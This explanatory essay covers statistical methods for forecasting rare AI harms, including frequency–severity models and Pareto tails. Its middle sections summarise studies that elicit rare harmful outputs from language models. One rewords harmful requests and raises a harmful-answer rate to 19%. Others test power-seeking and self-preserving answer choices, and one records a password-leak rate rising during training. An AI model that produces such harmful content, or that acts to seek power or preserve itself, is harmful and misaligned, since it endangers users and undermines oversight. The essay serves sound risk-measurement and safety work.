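| Flexible Farrington Algorithm | A threshold for detecting outbreaks | Weeks with past outbreaks | All weekly counts, some with less weight |
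| Lenza and Primiceri | Economic relationships and forecasts | Pandemic months, when estimating relationships | Their effect on forecast uncertainty |

Outbreak detection and flood estimation treat large values in opposite ways because they have different goals. Disease analysts give past outbreaks less weight because they make new ones harder to detect, whereas engineers keep large floods in the data because they need to estimate the probability of such floods. An AI forecaster who applied the disease rule to estimate expected harm would be using a method designed for a different purpose.

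The rules also require, with varying strictness, a reason that other people can check. Banks need a supervisor's approval and must publish the number and total amount of their exclusions. Flood analysts who choose their own cut-off should document why. The disease algorithm and the economic model use published formulas to reduce weights, so nobody has to justify each reduction separately.

For AI incidents, a forecaster can follow these rules by marking a report as excluded but keeping it in the data with the original figure, the reason and the evidence. The forecaster can then publish the result with and without the exclusion. In the chatbot example, the harm rate would be $18,000 per million queries if the fix has removed the risk and $200,000 if the past year is still a fair guide. If the same flaw later appears in another product, the forecaster can restore the $910,000 loss without searching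 for the original report.

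## How can a forecast keep rare events when there are few of them?

A forecaster can keep rare events by estimating how often incidents happen separately from how severe they are. Fitting a curve to the severity of all the large incidents then makes the forecast depend less on the exact size of any one. With only a dozen large incidents, the curve is still very uncertain. Tests of AI systems, hypothetical scenarios and expert judgement can add information about events missing from the records, although all three can understate the worst outcomes.

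### Frequency and severity

The frequency–severity model, which is standard in insurance, treats the harm in a period as a sum. If N incidents happen, with severities Z1, Z2 and so on, the total is

X = Z1 + Z2 + … + ZN

If the number of incidents doesn't depend on their severities, the expected total loss is the expected number of incidents multiplied by the average severity. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to catastrophic AI risks. It estimates the yearly rate as N/T, where N is the number of incidents recorded in T years, and the average severity as the mean of the recorded losses.

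Multiplying those two estimates gives the total recorded loss divided by T, which a forecaster could calculate without any model. The split helps only if the forecaster has a better estimate of severity than a plain average. The forecaster can, for example, treat ordinary and extreme incidents separately. In the Pareto illustration, with 100 incidents a year and a tail index of 1.2, the box-plot cut-off of 6.03 units can serve as the boundary.

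| Severity | Incidents a year | Average severity | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.03 units | 88.4 | 2.05 | 181 |
| Above 6.03 units | 11.6 | 36.2 | 419 |
| All | 100 | 6.00 | 600 |

The outlier rule now only assigns each incident to a row. One year of data is enough to estimate the first row well, because ordinary incidents are plentiful and none exceeds 6.03 units. The second row is much harder to estimate, mainly because a single enormous loss can multiply the average severity of large incidents several times, while their number typically varies by about 29% from year to year.

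Estimating frequency separately also makes it easy to allow for growth in use. Trout and colleagues base the price of AI insurance on severity × probability × usage, so an insurer can charge more for a heavily used system before its losses grow.

### A curve for the largest incidents

The generalised Pareto distribution, which Cirillo and Taleb fitted to deaths in war, describes severities above a threshold u:

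P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The left side is the probability that an incident exceeds x, given that it exceeds u. The parameter β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For a heavy tail, ξ equals 1/α, so the average is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

In the illustration, u is 6.03, ξ is 1/1.2 or 0.83, and β is 6.03/1.2 or 5.03. The chance that an incident exceeds 100 units then follows in three steps:

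1. The expression in brackets is 1 + 0.83 × (100 − 6.03)/5.03, or about 16.6.
2. Raising 16.6 to the power −1.2 gives 0.034, so about 1 in 29 of the incidents above the threshold exceeds 100 units.
3. Since 11.6% of all incidents exceed the threshold, the overall probability is 0.116 × 0.034, or 1 in 251.

This matches the true probability, and the calculation doesn't require any recorded incident above 100 units. The forecaster still has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold gives more incidents to fit, but in real data it may include ordinary incidents that follow a different pattern. A sensible check is to try several thresholds and see whether ξ stays roughly the same.

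### What twelve large incidents can show

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the curve from the record. Suppose one year has 88 ordinary incidents that average 2.05 units, and 12 larger ones of 6.2, 6.7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 17, 22, 34 and 85 units. The recorded harm totals 411 units, well below the expected 600.

The standard estimate of a Pareto tail index divides the number of large incidents by the sum of log(x/u) over those incidents. Here that is 12/9.71, or 1.24. The estimate is near the true value of 1.2 because this invented record follows a Pareto curve closely, as few real records would.

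The standard error is roughly α/√12, or about 0.35, and the 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 2.03. The data are therefore consistent with an infinite average, which any index of 1 or below implies, and also with an index of 2, at which the top 1% of incidents would account for only 10% of the harm. The forecaster would need about 140 large incidents, or twelve years of data at this rate, to rule out an infinite average if the true index is 1.2.

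The general formula gives even less precise estimates because it has two parameters to fit. With 12 incidents, the standard error of ξ is about 0.53 when its true value is 0.83.

### Forecasting failures from tests

Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its worst behaviour, can reveal some failures before anybody is harmed. Trout and colleagues suggest using it to bound severity where no loss history exists. If testers can't make a system pay out money without authorisation, its tail risk should be lower. But testers try far fewer inputs than customers do. A failure that occurs once in a hundred million queries has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of a million queries.

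Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure. They call this the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's response to the query shows a given behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a small chance of complying. Their forecast works as follows:

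1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, implies that the highest scores from many distributions lie close to such a line.
3. They extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert this score back to a probability.

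Suppose 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10^(−4). A tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the size of the exponent will be 2.67 for 1 in 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. Removing the highest scores as outliers would discard the only data this method uses.

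For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of responses. The table compares their method with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

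| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, or 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors must involve tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on the bell curve.

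Jones and colleagues also sampled whole responses from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, they forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the riskiest of many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

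All these results depend on deployment queries coming from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while real systems answer billions of queries, and they gave no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts. The method predicts how often a behaviour occurs, but a forecast of harm also needs an estimate of how much harm the behaviour does.

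### When deployment brings new kinds of query

Even small changes in wording can make a model much more likely to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked a model to reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

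Angell and colleagues measure such small probabilities by altering a model so that it misbehaves more often and sampling responses from the altered version. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also works without the fixed target sentences that Jones and colleagues used to save computing time.

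Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. But they had 25 versions of each request and split them at random, so almost every request appeared in both groups. The test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of the same requests, but it is little evidence that the forecast works for new requests.

The method of Jones and colleagues did worse on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

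Schwarzer and Niekum give two causes of such underestimates: the highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were especially effective attacks. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Fitting a better curve can't make up for the missing prompts if the common ones carry little information about them. Jones and colleagues may have seen fewer underestimates because all their queries about a given substance came from one instruction to a model, which probably made the queries more alike than real users' prompts.

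Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the large group's highest risk scores, and adjust the model to reduce the error. But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, their main method blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score.

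With this safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a simple navigation game with traps, the new method reduced it by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better in the game only when both forecasts were also corrected, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

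The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested only the kinds of prompt they had trained on. Developers can't train against a type of attack they have never thought of, so they still have to imagine new failures. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score, for example, covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one model and found that it leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

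### Whether to aim high

Underestimating a rare failure often costs more than overestimating it, and some scoring rules reflect this. One of them, the Itakura–Saito loss, gives an estimate p of a true probability q a penalty of

q/p − log(q/p) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. A forecaster who deletes every large event and then counts how many remain gets an estimate of zero, which has an infinite penalty.

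*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper compares methods for estimating the probability of outputs from small language models, using outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more, but a less biased method usually scored best when the penalties were roughly equal.

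Parulekar and Liu conclude that a cautious auditor may prefer the method that overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that an overestimate of unpredictable size isn't a reliable safety margin, and that a developer can add a margin to an accurate forecast instead. Adding a separate margin is better for a published forecast, since readers can see it and change it.

### Scenarios for events that have not happened

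Neither records nor tests cover failures that nobody has observed or looked for. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process they call dark speculation, modelled partly on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed invented attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Each round has five steps:

1. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
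2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its yearly probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The organisers add the expected losses from imagined events to those from observed ones.
5. They publish the story and the new total, then start again with another story.

Suppose observed incidents imply an expected harm of 600 units a year, and the underwriters think an imagined failure would happen once in 50 years and cause 5,000 units of harm. Including that failure adds 100 units a year, for a total of 700. An analyst with a 20% chance of considering the failure unprompted would leave out 80 of those 100 units on average.

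Separate groups matter because writers may be drawn to dramatic stories, and underwriters who did not write them can more easily assign a very low probability. But nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one. The model assumes that errors in these losses average out to zero, though Carpenter and colleagues also warn that writers may favour familiar or overdramatic events. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but a large overestimate can make the forecast worse. If the imagined failure truly contributes 100 units a year, an estimate above 200 leaves the total further from the truth than omitting the failure would.

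Carpenter and colleagues caution that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they have not imagined. They also note that the model assumes catastrophes arrive independently, although a newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks, and damage to power grids could spread to transport and finance.

Their formulas for the precision of the estimates require a finite variance, which rules out a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.2 because its variance is infinite. They also present no trial of the process for AI, so its accuracy there is unknown.

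### Expert estimates of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the harm from nine types of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. For each type, the expected annual damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one type, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. For the other eight types, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts.

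For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, they turned each answer into a PERT distribution, a bounded curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. With values of $1 million, $2 million and $30 million, the mean is $6.5 million. Lowering the maximum to $10 million cuts the mean to about $3.2 million, although the most likely value hasn't changed. An expert who gives too narrow a range can therefore understate expected harm, much as a forecaster can by deleting outliers.

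This seems to have happened with the simulated experts. In two of the nine scenarios, their estimates implied that the AI available in 2025 would reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated ones. The human estimates also had a heavier tail, with a mean above the upper quartile.

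The ranges in the human estimates express uncertainty about average damage, so even these estimates don't show how much damage varies between attacks or describe the worst ones. Murray and colleagues write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that modelling this tail separately would probably be more accurate than expecting experts to allow for it in an average. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

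Some methods cut off more of the tail after the experts have finished. Enríquez trims simulated losses to the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, then reports a "worst annual loss" of $81,589 at the 95% level. The 95th percentile of the trimmed results is only the 86th percentile of the originals, so losses exceed that figure in about one in seven simulated years.

### What to report

A forecaster with few large events can show how much each one affects the forecast, though the uncertainty will remain. The table does this for the record with 12 large incidents. It assumes no incident can exceed 10,000 units, because the expected harm could otherwise be infinite. The last two rows use the ends of the 95% interval for the tail index.

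| Version of the forecast | Tail index | Expected annual harm | Chance of an incident above 100 units next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1.24 | 510 | 31% |
| Without the 85-unit incident | 1.56 | 360 | 13% |
| Without the 34-unit incident | 1.38 | 410 | 20% |
| Without the 22-unit incident | 1.31 | 440 | 24% |
| All incidents, lightest plausible tail | 2.03 | 320 | 4% |
| All incidents, heaviest plausible tail | 0.64 | 3,000 | 86% |

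Removing the largest incident from the data still lowers the expected harm forecast by the fitted curve by more than a quarter. The exact size of that incident matters less. If it had been 850 units instead of 85, the recorded total would have almost tripled, while the forecast would have risen by a little over half.

The range for the tail is much wider than the differences between the first four rows, so a forecaster who published only those rows would make the result look too certain. The upper end of the range also depends heavily on the assumed maximum. Raising that maximum from 10,000 to 1 million units would increase the upper end from 3,000 to about 15,000 and leave the 320 almost unchanged. The range also leaves out uncertainty about unreported incidents and about whether a Pareto curve is right.

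The same table should have a row for each excluded incident, with the reason, such as "duplicate of another entry". Scenario and expert estimates should have their own rows, because readers may trust them less than recorded harm and want to see the total without them. The last column is still meaningful even if the average is infinite.
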